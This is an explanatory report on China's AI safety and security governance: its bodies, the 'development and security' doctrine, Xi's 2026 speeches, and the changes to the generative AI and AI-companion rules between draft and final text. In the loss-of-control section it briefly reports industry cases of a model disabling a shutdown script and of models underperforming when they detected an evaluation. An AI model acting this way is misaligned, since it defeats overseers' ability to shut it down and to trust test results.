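# China's technical AI safety and security work, and how it is weighed against development

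## What "anquan" means and which bodies are responsible

China's technical work on AI safety and security consists of rules, standards, tests and warnings. Chinese authorities and their experts use these to try to manage the risks of AI while promoting its use across the economy, and officials say the two aims deserve equal weight. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the first binding rules on AI in the early 2020s, covering recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Since then, the authorities have added rules for generative AI, a national risk framework that reached its third version in September 2026, and a plan for a mandatory standard on AI agents. China has no general AI law, and no single agency oversees the field.

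The word *anquan* (安全), which is central to almost every document in the field, means both "safety" and "security". English speakers tend to use "safety" for harm in general, such as harm from a fault in an aircraft, and "security" when they fear an attacker. The Center for AI Policy drew that distinction in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), when Britain's AI Safety Institute renamed itself the AI Security Institute. Chinese has no such pair of words, so *anquan* can refer to catastrophic risks from advanced systems, to the cybersecurity of a model, or to "content security", meaning control over politically sensitive output, as Sheehan (2024) notes in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*. He writes "safety/security" where the context doesn't show which is meant.

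Official translations do not settle whether *anquan* means "safety" or "security", because they use both. The English text of the *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* from TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, uses "safety" in the title and "security" in the first principle, which puts "equal emphasis on development and security". A 2025 set of industry commitments uses *anquan* once in its Chinese title and "Security and Safety" in its English title, as reproduced by the news site IT Home (IT之家, *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*, 2025).

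*Anquan* covers a wide range of risks in the newest version of the national framework, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The list includes models that invent facts, attackers who plant instructions in a model's input so that it produces illegal information, stolen model weights, foreign export controls that cut off chips and software, robots that injure people, and models that deceive their testers or refuse a user's orders. An English reader would file these under reliability, content control, cybersecurity, trade policy, product safety and loss of control. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, an article in the Korean outlet OhmyNews, singled out the entry on export controls. It argues that Americans fear technology escaping human control, while Beijing fears technology escaping the order of state and society. This contrast is slightly oversimplified, since TC260 also lists loss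 of human control as a risk.

The CAC released a national standard for generative AI services in March 2025. It lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values" such as undermining national unity, according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). A set of sample test questions, which its sellers marketed as a supplement to the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

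By contrast, *anquan* appears to mean public safety in the decision of the Third Plenum, a July 2024 meeting of the Communist Party leadership. The decision calls for an AI *anquan* oversight system in a passage on public safety, after food and drug safety and biosecurity, and deals with AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan concludes that the leadership had large-scale threats to the public in mind. It is less certain which threats they meant. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, while an article in the party newspaper *People's Daily* called for research into "frontier safety technology". Sheehan told China Media Project that leaders no longer saw AI governance mainly as the management of public opinion, which they could leave to the CAC.

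Alex Colville, a researcher at China Media Project, reads the generative AI standard as a warning against assuming that Chinese and Western ideas of safety are converging. He and Sheehan are looking at different documents, and they disagree less than it seems. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, acknowledge that control of political content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules. The hazards listed in a Chinese text are the best guide to what it means by "AI *anquan*". Chinese specialists narrow the word by adding another in front, as in *wangluo anquan* (network security) and *shuju anquan* (data security). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, distinguishes AI *anquan* from both in its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), arguing that AI risks take more varied forms, are harder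 to test for and don't fit the old management methods well.

### Models, agents and loss of control

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what existing systems can do, so which models count changes as the technology advances. A model is open-weight if anyone can download, run and modify its parameters, the numbers set during training. One example is Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Developers of open-weight models cannot fix every downloaded copy, and users may remove the safeguards.

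An AI agent plans multi-step tasks and carries them out with tools, while a chatbot only answers. Its operator may let it browse the internet, run programs or change files, so a mistake in its reasoning can lead it to take a wrong action.

Loss of control (失控, *shikong*) means that an AI system acts outside human direction in a way that people cannot readily stop or correct. This term also covers a wide range of cases. TC260 applies it to a single robot going astray in a fleet and, in its statement of principles, to the danger that AI as a whole may not remain under human control. TC260 also takes cases between these extremes from industry reports, in which one model altered or disabled a shutdown script to continue its task and other models deliberately did worse once they detected an evaluation. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that a May 2026 policy on agents names "operational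 loss of control" as a security risk.

### The bodies and whom they answer to

The table mostly follows the mid-2026 map of ministries in Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The State Council is China's cabinet. The party's commissions set direction for the ministries and in some fields outrank them.

| Body | Who stands above it | What it does on AI |
|---|---|---|
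| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | The party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission | Regulates online content, algorithms and data; clears public generative AI services through filing (备案), a registration before launch |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | State Council | Promotes and regulates the technology industry; shapes technical standards |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | State Council | Plans the economy, including investment and computing infrastructure |
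| Ministry of Science and Technology | State Council; the party's Central Science and Technology Commission | Funds research; its expert committee wrote ethical norms for AI in 2021 |
| Ministry of State Security (MSS) | State Council; the party's security organs | Deals with espionage and threats to the state |
| Ministry of Public Security | State Council; the party's security organs | Polices cybercrime and companies' network security |
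| TC260 | Standardization Administration of China; guidance from the CAC | Writes cybersecurity and AI safety standards |
| CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre | CAC | Issues security warnings; organised the drafting of the second national framework |
| CAICT | MIIT | Tests models and convenes companies |

Accounts differ on who controls the CAC. China Media Project places it directly under the party's Propaganda Department. Asia Society places it under the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and adds that the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, also directs the commission's general office and is a deputy head of propaganda. Asia Society's account is more exact, and Zhuang's overlapping posts explain how one could arrive at the other. In both accounts, the CAC, which decides whether a chatbot may launch, has close ties to the officials who manage public opinion.

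TC260 formally belongs to the national standards administration, but Sheehan and Singer count both it and CNCERT/CC among the organisations under the CAC. The CAC credited CNCERT/CC with organising the work on version 2.0 of the national framework, in the announcement that Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* translates. For version 3.0, TC260 itself organised the drafters, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The announcement names only two of the participants, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a data and technology centre of the CAC, so CNCERT/CC may still have taken part.

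The two security ministries enforce rules and assess threats. The Ministry of Public Security runs the graded protection system, which requires companies to secure their networks according to how important those networks are, and its cyber police punish misuse of AI. In June 2026 they publicised a penalty for a fake AI-generated interview with a police officer, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), the monthly bulletin of the law firm Merits & Tree (植德律师事务所). The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is less visible, but in September 2026 its minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure.

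Much of the technical skill is in lower-level institutions. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a late 2024 survey of Chinese institutions comparable to the British and American AI safety institutes, describes two state-backed laboratories at length. The Shanghai AI Laboratory runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform for evaluating models, and has built a benchmark that includes tests of whether models help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, with money from the city and the science ministry, runs FlagEval, whose "safety and values" tests cover slander of the Communist Party as well as content useful for cyberattacks. Both laboratories, like CAICT, belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces this network's origins to the worries of a few Chinese scientists in the late 2010s.

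Companies help to write the documents that will apply to them. Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi and Ant Group helped draft TC260's guide on the safe use of AI, *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), alongside CNCERT/CC, several state testing centres and two large banks. Of the 17 companies that signed a safety pledge in December 2024, ten contributed to the generative AI standard, according to China Media Project, which does not name the ten. The companies bring knowledge that officials lack, and they get an early say over their own obligations.

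Asia Society calls the result an "expertise-authority gap". The power to stop a frontier model's release lies with agencies that were not built to test such models, rather than with the institutes that can test them. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* similarly concludes that the CAC would probably make the decision if the state ever blocked a model on safety grounds.

### From law to voluntary pledge

Chinese AI policy has several layers, from binding rules to voluntary ones, with law at the top, as Kwan Yee Ng of the Beijing group Concordia AI explained in a 2024 talk, *AI Policy in China*. The government announced plans for an AI law in 2023, and on 31 July 2026 an NDRC spokesman said that it would speed up the drafting, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from a state engineering centre, 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心. Until such a law exists, AI companies must follow older laws on cybersecurity,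 data and personal information. For serious breaches, the Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover.

Departmental regulations come next, and the CAC and the ministries issue them within their own fields. They include the rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, as well as the interim measures on human-like AI services, which took effect in July 2026 and are listed in an earlier issue of the same bulletin. A company that ignores the generative AI rules can expect warnings and orders to correct the fault, then suspension of the service if it refuses. The larger commercial risk comes before launch, because a company cannot legally launch a public generative AI service without filing.

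A mandatory national standard sets binding technical requirements. Under the Standardization Law, nobody may sell a product or provide a service that does not meet them. In July 2026 the Standardization Administration approved a plan to draft such a standard on basic safety requirements for AI agents. The standard is not finished, so companies are not yet bound by it.

Companies face no penalty simply for ignoring a recommended standard, but these standards gain force when a regulator uses them to judge whether companies meet a compulsory requirement. This has happened even with technical documents, which rank below recommended standards. In February 2024 TC260 published a technical document on generative AI, and Ng reported later that year that the self-assessments companies had to complete for registration largely followed it. A developer could disregard the document, but it then had to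 explain to the CAC why its service was safe.

Most technical documents cannot be enforced that way. Sheehan and Singer stress that the national framework, for example, does not bind anyone. But a company that ignores it loses advance notice of later standards. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and ten days after version 2.0 it invited organisations to help write a standard on grading risks. Material in a technical document can also be left out when it is developed into a national standard. In the February 2024 document, TC260 told providers to watch for long-term risks such as deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons, although it set no tests for them. Ng found that the first draft of the national standard, three months later, left those risks out.

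Voluntary pledges are the least binding. Seventeen companies signed the December 2024 commitments under an industry alliance that CAICT manages (the newsletter *AI Safety in China #19* gives the same number). CAICT has promised to follow up through disclosure and testing, but a company that breaks its commitments faces embarrassment but no fine. Another voluntary pact, on AI agents and personal information, appeared in July 2026.

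### Where promotion and control meet

MIIT both promotes AI and works on its safety. In June 2026, according to the Merits & Tree bulletin, it issued a three-year plan to spread AI through the telecommunications industry and published a list of model applications. Its institute CAICT runs safety tests on the same industry's products and manages the industry's pledges. The NDRC is in a similar position. Its spokesman promised faster work on the AI law and, at the same press conference, praised Chinese open models for passing 10 billion downloads worldwide.

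The CAC and the two security ministries have no comparable stake in the industry's growth. But the division is not strict. TC260 prepared the third national framework under CAC guidance, and that document calls innovation in AI the "first priority". The split extends to the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leadership body. Asia Society places Cai Qi, who has a seat on the commission above the CAC, on the side of information control and security. It places Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who oversees economic planning and science, on the side of development. Xi Jinping has balanced such portfolios instead of giving AI to one chain of command. The CAC, the NDRC and MIIT therefore jointly issued the May 2026 policy on agents, and rules of that kind need the consent of officials responsible for both growth and control.

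## The principle of coordinating development and security

Officials who promote AI and officials who regulate it can sign the same policy because both can appeal to the same formula. One common wording is *tongchou fazhan he anquan* (统筹发展和安全), "coordinate development and security", where *tongchou* means planning several things as a whole. Another is *fazhan he anquan bingzhong* (发展和安全并重), "give equal weight to development and security". The meanings differ slightly, because an official can coordinate two goals without giving them equal weight. Xi Jinping has used both wordings about new technology, the first to the Politburo in January 2026 and the second to a foreign audience that July.

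### From growth first to growth with security

Before Xi, the party openly ranked development above security. Deng Xiaoping declared in 1992 that development was the "fixed principle", and Jiang Zemin made the phrase official doctrine in 1997. Xi began to qualify it a year after he became party leader. In November 2013, while arguing for a new National Security Commission, he called national security and social stability the precondition of reform and development (reprinted in Lanzhou University's 2025 collection of his remarks). When the commission first met, on 15 April 2014, he said that development is the foundation of security and security is a precondition for development (Xi, 2014, *A Holistic View of National Security*). He explained that a wealthy country can build a strong army, which can then protect the country.

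Xi also defined security broadly in that speech, listing eleven fields that ranged from territory and the armed forces to culture, technology and ecology. He called the people's security the "ultimate goal" and political security the "fundamental task". In party usage, political security means above all the survival of Communist Party rule.

The introduction to the Center for Strategic Translation's *A Deep Study in Implementing Xi Jinping Thought* dates the exact phrase "coordinate development and security" to a foreign policy conference in 2014. For several years the phrase appeared only in security documents and in the security sections of broader ones. Economic officials kept calling development the "first priority", as did the Five-Year Plan of 2016. The new phrase spread faster from 2018, and the 14th Five-Year Plan devoted a section to it in 2021. Drawing on research by the political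 scientist Howard Wang, the editors take this slow spread as a sign that Xi had to win over the rest of the leadership. Slogans are indirect evidence, but they are one of the few outward signs of disagreement among the party's leaders. The editors add that slowing growth and the trade war with the United States probably helped Xi's case.

The State Council issued its national AI plan in 2017, when economic planners were still using the older language. The table lists the main wording on safety in that plan and in later AI texts.

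| Date | Text | Operative words | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council's plan for a new generation of AI | "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控) | Set a standard for AI, beside the goal of making China a world centre of AI innovation by 2030 |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced | "equal emphasis on development and security" | Applied the formula to AI for a foreign audience and asked that AI remain under human control |
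| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | an "oversight system" (监管制度) for AI safety | Asked for an institution, in the chapter on national security |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session on AI | "technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response" | Named the machinery that officials should build |
| October 2025 | Party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) | "coordinate development and security" | Made the formula one of six guiding principles and listed AI among the fields where the state should build up its security capacity |
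| January 2026 | Politburo study session on future industries | "technology out of control" (技术失控) | Named loss of control as a risk of new technology in general |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech at the World AI Conference | "forestall loss of control" (防范失控) | Named loss of control as a risk of AI |

The 2017 standard has barely changed, and Xi repeated all three of its adjectives in July 2026. But the instructions to officials have become more concrete. In 2017 officials had to ensure that AI had certain qualities, and by 2025 they had to build systems to detect dangers, warn of them and respond.

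Some of this was already part of emergency planning before the April 2025 session. On 25 February 2025 the government replaced its 2005 national emergency plan with one that lists AI safety among the risks officials should monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Three days later a Politburo session on public safety grouped AI with natural disasters, industrial accidents, and food and drug safety, and called for prevention. *AI Safety in China #19* treats both as follow-up to the Third Plenum decision. In July 2025 the Chinese hosts of the World AI Conference took up similar themes in an action plan for other governments. According to Xinhua's full text, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AI brings "unprecedented" opportunities and "unprecedented" risks.

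The official summary of the Politburo's January 2026 study session left out much of what Xi said about risk. The session covered "future industries", which include quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain–computer interfaces and AI-driven robots, and Yu Xiaohui of the research institute CAICT gave the briefing. Xinhua released the summary the next day. In CSIS's translation, *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), Xi asks officials only to "guard against related risks". The party journal *Qiushi* printed the full speech on 1 June, according to Sinocism's *Qiushi 2026 Issue 11* (2026). In that text, *前瞻布局和发展未来产业*, Xi (2026) named the risks as technology out of control, breakdowns of ethics and the misuse of data. He also asked for the same monitoring, warning and response systems as in April 2025.

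Outsiders often have only the summaries, and counting mentions of severe risk in them will probably produce an undercount. Interest in technology is easier to measure than interest in its dangers. Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building "future industries"* (2026) puts the share of the current Politburo's study sessions that dealt with technology at about a quarter, up from around 15 percent between 2018 and 2023. But a session on technology can be almost entirely about growth, which was also the subject of most of the January speech.

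### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his first in-person speech at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi (2026) made four proposals. The first covered openness, open-source technology and growth, and the second covered safety. He asked governments to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI. These terms match two of the classes in the national risk framework, where inherent risks are flaws in the technology itself and secondary risks are its wider effects on society. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning, emergency response, and measures against abuse and malicious use, and said that AI must always be under human control.

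Most of that list came from the April 2025 Politburo session. In Shanghai, though, Xi recommended to other countries what he had earlier asked of Chinese officials, and near the end he added a warning about loss of control. In the Chinese version of the bilingual text, he said that the faster AI advances, the more precisely governments must judge how far regulation should go, and the more promptly they must improve their measures against loss of control. The official English version has "precise and effective" oversight instead and omits the idea of judging how far to go. An official who reads the Chinese could take it as a caution against regulating too much as well as too little.

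The two versions also differ on the formula itself. In Chinese, Xi said that China always gives development and security equal weight. The official English leaves out the equality and says that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", so a foreign reader gets a stronger statement about safety than a Chinese reader does. Both versions then compare AI to a fine horse that should run fast and steadily.

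*President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), an account from the same day by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, keeps the demand for human control but omits the sentence on loss of control. The January summary had a similar gap. Any summary of a speech leaves something out, so the omission does not prove that officials wanted to play down loss of control.

Xi ended his passage on safety by saying that countries should "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and should not place their own security above that of others. He named no country, but the obvious target is American restrictions on China's access to technology, since the United States justifies its chip export controls on national security grounds. The headline of WYSU's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) also places the speech in the context of those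 restrictions.

The complaint is somewhat at odds with Xi's own doctrine, which already defines national security broadly, across eleven fields. He would presumably defend himself by pointing to the second half of the complaint. In 2014 he asked China to attend to the "common security" of the world alongside its own, and on that view a country may define its security broadly as long as this does not harm others. The United States could reply that it is protecting itself against military uses of AI. Neither side is likely to accept the other's judgment of what counts as overstretching.

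### Why security counts as part of development

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang gave the best-known argument for treating safety as a condition of growth. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025, he compared AI to a car on a highway, saying that a driver who cannot rely on the brakes will not dare to accelerate. He also called unchecked international competition in AI a "gray rhino", meaning a highly probable but neglected danger, and promised that China would not compete recklessly. According to *AI Safety in China #19*, top officials had rarely used the term for a specific risk, and in finance its use had tended to coincide with government action.

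The comparison with brakes treats safety as a means to speed. It works well for many everyday problems. For example, a hospital is more likely to buy a diagnostic system that has passed good tests, so the developer gains from the testing. The comparison is less useful when the safe course would be to delay a system for years or not to build it, because the developer gains nothing from stopping. Ding's warning about competition is more relevant to such cases, since countries that race each other have a reason to skip precautions they would otherwise take.

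The other half of Xi's 2014 formula, that development is the foundation of security, implies that slow development is itself dangerous. A researcher at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close ties to the security authorities, made this point explicitly in a December 2024 essay. The essay, which *AI Safety in China #19* summarises, lists developing more slowly than other countries among the security risks of AI, together with deepfakes, cyberattacks and systems that nobody can explain. The researcher also rejects the idea of developing first and governing later. Still, if falling behind is a security risk, an official who holds back a powerful model gives up some security as well as some growth, so a concern for security can lead the official to approve the model.

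This reasoning also explains why Chinese texts treat dependence on foreign chips as a safety problem. In early 2022 the party's propaganda department and the office of the National Security Commission distributed a national security manual, with a chapter on the formula, to party committees across the country. *Uphold the Integration of Development and Security*, the Center for Strategic Translation's English version of that chapter, describes China's "Achilles' heel" as the "strangleholds" (卡脖子, literally "gripping the neck") in its supply chains, where foreign powers can cut off technology that Chinese firms need. It says that using development to advance security is no longer enough, and that officials must also use "security to protect development". In his January 2026 speech Xi asked for "extraordinary measures" to break such strangleholds.

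Using domestic chips and software can reduce some safety risks. If a power grid relies on AI that needs foreign chips and software, a foreign government may be able to disrupt the grid by stopping supplies or updates. But a domestic chip does not make a model more honest or easier to control. Because *anquan* covers both supply disruptions and model behavior, officials can count spending on chip factories as work on AI *anquan* even if it addresses only the first.

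The Center's editors are unsure how sincere the security language is. The manual also justifies reducing inequality and pollution on security grounds, although the party had wanted both for other reasons. The editors suspect that talk of danger may be the easiest way to get a reluctant bureaucracy to act, or to persuade a leader preoccupied with security. They find the security case for self-reliance less forced than the others.

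### Whether one goal comes first

Chen Wenqing, then head of the Ministry of State Security, called development the party's "top priority" in a *People's Daily* essay on 31 December 2020. In the same essay, he wrote that neither development nor security could have priority at the expense of the other. He reconciled the two statements by treating the goals as parts of one whole, like the two wheels of a cart. The Center for Strategic Translation's editors are sceptical, and point out that in practice security agencies gained a formal role in planning the economy, which gave Chen and officials like him more influence.

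According to that account, the formula determines who takes part in a decision, and the participants decide the outcome. AI policy fits this account, since each of the three agencies behind the May 2026 policy on agents could cite the formula in support of its own position.

Other statements don't clearly rank development and security either. The 2022 manual called economic development "still our essential and foundational work", then added that material living standards "are not everything". Chen Changsheng, who helped to draft the government's annual report in March 2025, said that AI should develop "under the premise of ensuring safety", which seems to put safety first. At the World AI Conference that July, Premier Li Qiang acknowledged that how to balance the two "urgently requires further consensus from the entire society", according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. In January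 2026 Xi called for regulation that would both keep industry lively and manage it well, but did not say what should happen if officials could not do both.

*Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* (Yao, 2025) offers a more practical version of the principle. Yao Xu, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes the policy as "two hands, both strong". He warns that risks may get out of control if innovation outpaces governance, and that poor governance may stifle innovation. He proposes building security in from the earliest research, varying oversight at deployment, and monitoring systems once they are running. This would prevent some conflicts between development and security, because flaws are usually easier to fix early, but it would not settle the rest. For example, a company might want to release the weights of a model that would help many small firms, then learn from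 a late test that the model can also find serious flaws in banking software. Officials could cite "two hands, both strong" to justify releasing the weights, delaying the release or restricting who may use the model.

Xi's July 2026 speech left a similar choice open by supporting both open-source AI and tighter regulation. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China concluded that China was not yet ready to give up open-source AI. She also expected tighter regulation, with more testing of capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may release.

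Under this principle, officials cannot use growth as an excuse to ignore security, or security as an excuse to stop AI development. Between these extremes, the principle does not rank one above the other in general, so officials have to judge each case and may be blamed for the result. The one clear exception is political security, which was described as the "fundamental task" in 2014. Officials may weigh a cybersecurity risk against economic benefits, but they have little room to make the same trade-off when a chatbot's answers challenge the party's right to rule.

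### The dispute over what leaders mean

Xiaomeng Lu, a director at the consultancy Eurasia Group, sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" in the July speech. Writing in the same DigiChina forum, she bases this mainly on where Xi put his remarks on safety. She says leaders used to leave safety to the end of a speech or mention it briefly among other topics, whereas Xi gave inherent and secondary risks a prominent place and asked for early warning. He had also spent more time on AI safety at a national science conference a few days before. Lu links the change to the progress of Chinese models. While they lagged behind, decision-makers saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought regulating applications was enough. Now that the models are near the frontier, China also has to show foreign governments and customers that it shares their concerns.

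Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. The January speech is some evidence against pure opportunism, because Xi gave it to the Politburo in a closed session, and the first public summary left out his remark about technology getting out of control. This evidence is limited because the remark was a few words in a long speech about industry, and *Qiushi* printed it only weeks before the Shanghai conference. Lu also notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on foundation models, the general-purpose models that developers build applications on.

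Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a research institute in Berlin, thinks the speech leaves it unclear whether Xi or other leaders are worried about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend. "Controllable", a word that Chinese AI policy has used for years, can refer to political control, to cybersecurity or to a preference for domestic technology. She agrees that the speech contained something new, because as far as she knows Xi had never before spoken of loss of control as a risk specific to AI.

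Arcesati thinks the best hint of concern about alignment is the word "inherent", which may refer to flaws in the design of models. The hint is weak, because inherent risks in the national framework also include ordinary technical faults. She also cites an essay that the party's main theory journal published the day before the speech. She thinks it suggests a wider idea of human control, in which people keep their own judgment and power in a society full of AI. A government with that idea might worry about people handing their decisions to a perfectly obedient machine, whereas Western debates about superintelligence concentrate on machines that do not obey.

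Both analysts work from speeches, while China Media Project looks at what companies must do to put a chatbot on the market and finds that these requirements centre on political control. China Media Project's Colville read the generative AI standard and tested three Chinese models from companies that had signed the December 2024 safety pledge or helped to draft the standard. He asked each model in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1 named no programmes and responded with praise for the government's efforts to preserve traditional cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some programmes, but added government-sponsored initiatives and a reminder about national unity. When asked about democratization in Taiwan, Zhipu's model replied that no such process existed.

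The trial is small and cannot show what leaders fear. A government that censors answers about Taiwan may also worry about a model that resists shutdown. Colville was also writing in 2025, before Xi's two speeches of 2026. He has the stronger evidence on the narrower question of which kind of safety the state has enforced, because a company needs the regulator's approval to launch a chatbot, while a speech does not oblige it to run any test. The 2014 doctrine's emphasis on political security also supports his view. Lu may still be right that leaders take severe risks more seriously than they did.

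Two months after the Shanghai speech, journalists asked the foreign ministry about warnings from American AI researchers, some of whom had said that AI could kill everyone. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied almost in Xi's words. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that he called for better-calibrated regulation and prompt safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", and said that China puts equal emphasis on development and security. In the remarks PTI quotes, he did not explain what getting out of control would involve.

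## How the balance changes rules as they are drafted

Chinese regulators usually publish a draft of a new rule, invite comments and issue the final text some months later. Because the formula of equal weight leaves hard cases to officials, the changes between a draft and its final text are some of the best evidence of how they decide. This evidence is limited because the published texts rarely show who asked for a change, and because a regulator that expects objections may begin with a stricter draft than it intends to keep.

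### Generative AI, April to July 2023

The CAC published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. Asia Financial's *China Takes First Steps Towards Standardising AI Industry* reports that companies would have to submit a security assessment before launching a service to the public, keep its output in line with core socialist values, take responsibility for the legality of their training data and take steps against discrimination. No company could have met some of the draft's requirements. Article 4 required generated content to be true and accurate, and Article 7 required providers to guarantee the same of their training data. Language models write by predicting likely words, so they sometimes produce falsehoods, and nobody can verify every document in a training set that covers much of the internet. If forbidden output was discovered, the provider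 would have three months to retrain the model or otherwise prevent it from producing the same content again.

The final measures, which took effect on 15 August 2023, replaced these guarantees with a duty to take effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable and to improve the quality of training data. They also dropped the three-month deadline. Providers must now act promptly when they find illegal content, and retraining is one of the remedies they can use. The CAC also removed the draft's fines of up to 100,000 yuan and relied instead on the penalties in existing laws.

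The scope changed too. Article 2 of the final text exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A bank can therefore run a model for its own staff, and a laboratory can train one for research, without following the measures. Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan, two legal scholars who drafted model AI laws, defend this approach in a 2025 article in *Science*, written with co-authors from Alibaba, DeepSeek and elsewhere. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, they argue that China has made a friendly environment for innovation by regulating the providers of services and exempting research and the open release of models. They also mention "extreme risks" from the misuse of open models and recommend more caution with frontier models. The exemption suits frontier models least, because thieves can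 steal their weights, and the models can misbehave inside a company's own network, before the public has used them.

Officials also expanded the passages on support for industry. The final text adds the formula of equal weight and encourages shared computing power and public sources of training data. The CAC had issued the draft alone, but six other bodies signed the final measures with it, including the NDRC, MIIT and the science ministry. This fits the view that the formula works by determining who takes part, although the signatures don't prove that those ministries asked for the changes.

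The final text still requires providers to uphold core socialist values, and it explicitly bans content that incites people to subvert state power. Officials accepted that chatbots would sometimes get facts wrong, but they were less tolerant of political content.

Even the softened rules required testing, which at first delayed some launches and pushed some companies away from generative AI, according to Sheehan, cited in Mint's *China is moving fast on AI. It’s also keeping it in line*. He nevertheless cites China as evidence that a country can regulate AI and remain competitive. Mint supports him with figures from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which lists 35 notable models from Chinese institutions in 2025 and 59 from the United States. But Chinese companies achieved this under the July text, so their success is weak evidence about what would have happened under the April draft, with its guarantee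 of accuracy and three-month deadline.

### AI companions, December 2025 to April 2026

The CAC's rules on emotionally interactive AI, meaning chatbots that act as friends, partners or relatives, went through a similar process, but officials loosened some clauses and tightened others. The CAC published a draft in December 2025 and issued the final text with four other agencies on 10 April 2026. The table follows the comparison in AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026).

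| Article in the final text | December 2025 draft | April 2026 text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, scope | All "human-like" AI | Only services with "continuous emotional interaction"; educational tutoring bots and productivity assistants fall outside | Looser |
| 6, encouraged uses | Care of the elderly and the passing on of culture | Adds childcare and support for special populations | More promotion |
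| 8, banned content | No separate ban for minors | Bans content for minors that may lead them to imitate unsafe behaviour, produce extreme emotions, form bad habits or otherwise suffer in body or mind | Stricter |
| 13, emergencies | A human must take over when, for example, a user talks of suicide | The provider must take "necessary intervention measures" and reach a guardian or emergency contact | Looser |
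| 14, minors | One "minor mode" | Several modes by age group, parental consent for users under 14, and a ban on virtual partners and virtual family members for all minors | Stricter |

The chapter that contains the encouraged uses also got a new name. Officials changed "service regulation" to "service promotion and regulation".

The narrower scope removes a conflict with industrial policy. Most modern assistants converse in a human-like way, so the draft might have covered office software and tutoring programs. Mint reports that the government's "AI Plus" programme aims to raise the penetration rate of new-generation smart devices and agents above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. A rule on all human-like AI would have burdened many products this programme promotes.

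The change to Article 13 is harder to defend on safety grounds. Suicide is as serious as any harm a chatbot can contribute to, so officials did not simply give the strongest protection against the worst harms. Cost more likely explains the change. To meet the draft's requirement, a service with millions of users would need trained staff on duty at all hours, and its software would send them many false alarms. A provider can meet the final requirement with automated help and a message to a relative. AI Safety in China had expected regulators to remove duties that companies would struggle to carry out on a large scale, and it interprets the final text as doing so. Whether users are less safe depends on how well the automated measures work, but the final text gives providers more room to cut corners.

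Companies got no such relief from the rules on children. The ban on virtual partners loses them customers and requires them to check users' ages. The new clause on harmful content is also vague. Almost any conversation "may" affect a child's mental health, so a cautious company has to block more than the regulator wanted. This strictness has a political precedent in the government's 2021 decision to limit minors to about three hours of online games a week. Dai Xin, a vice dean of Peking University's law school, told *Legal Daily* in July 2026 that Chinese AI governance reuses tools from the regulation of social media, online games and e-commerce. An age-based mode is one of those tools, so regulators already knew how to write the rule and companies already knew how to build the mode.

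The two cases suggest that officials put threats to political order and harm to children above the cost to industry. They relaxed requirements on factual accuracy and some protections for adults, mainly where compliance would have been impossible or its cost would have risen with every additional user. Two rules are a small sample, and neither deals with loss of control or help with weapons, so they provide little evidence of how officials would weigh those dangers against growth.

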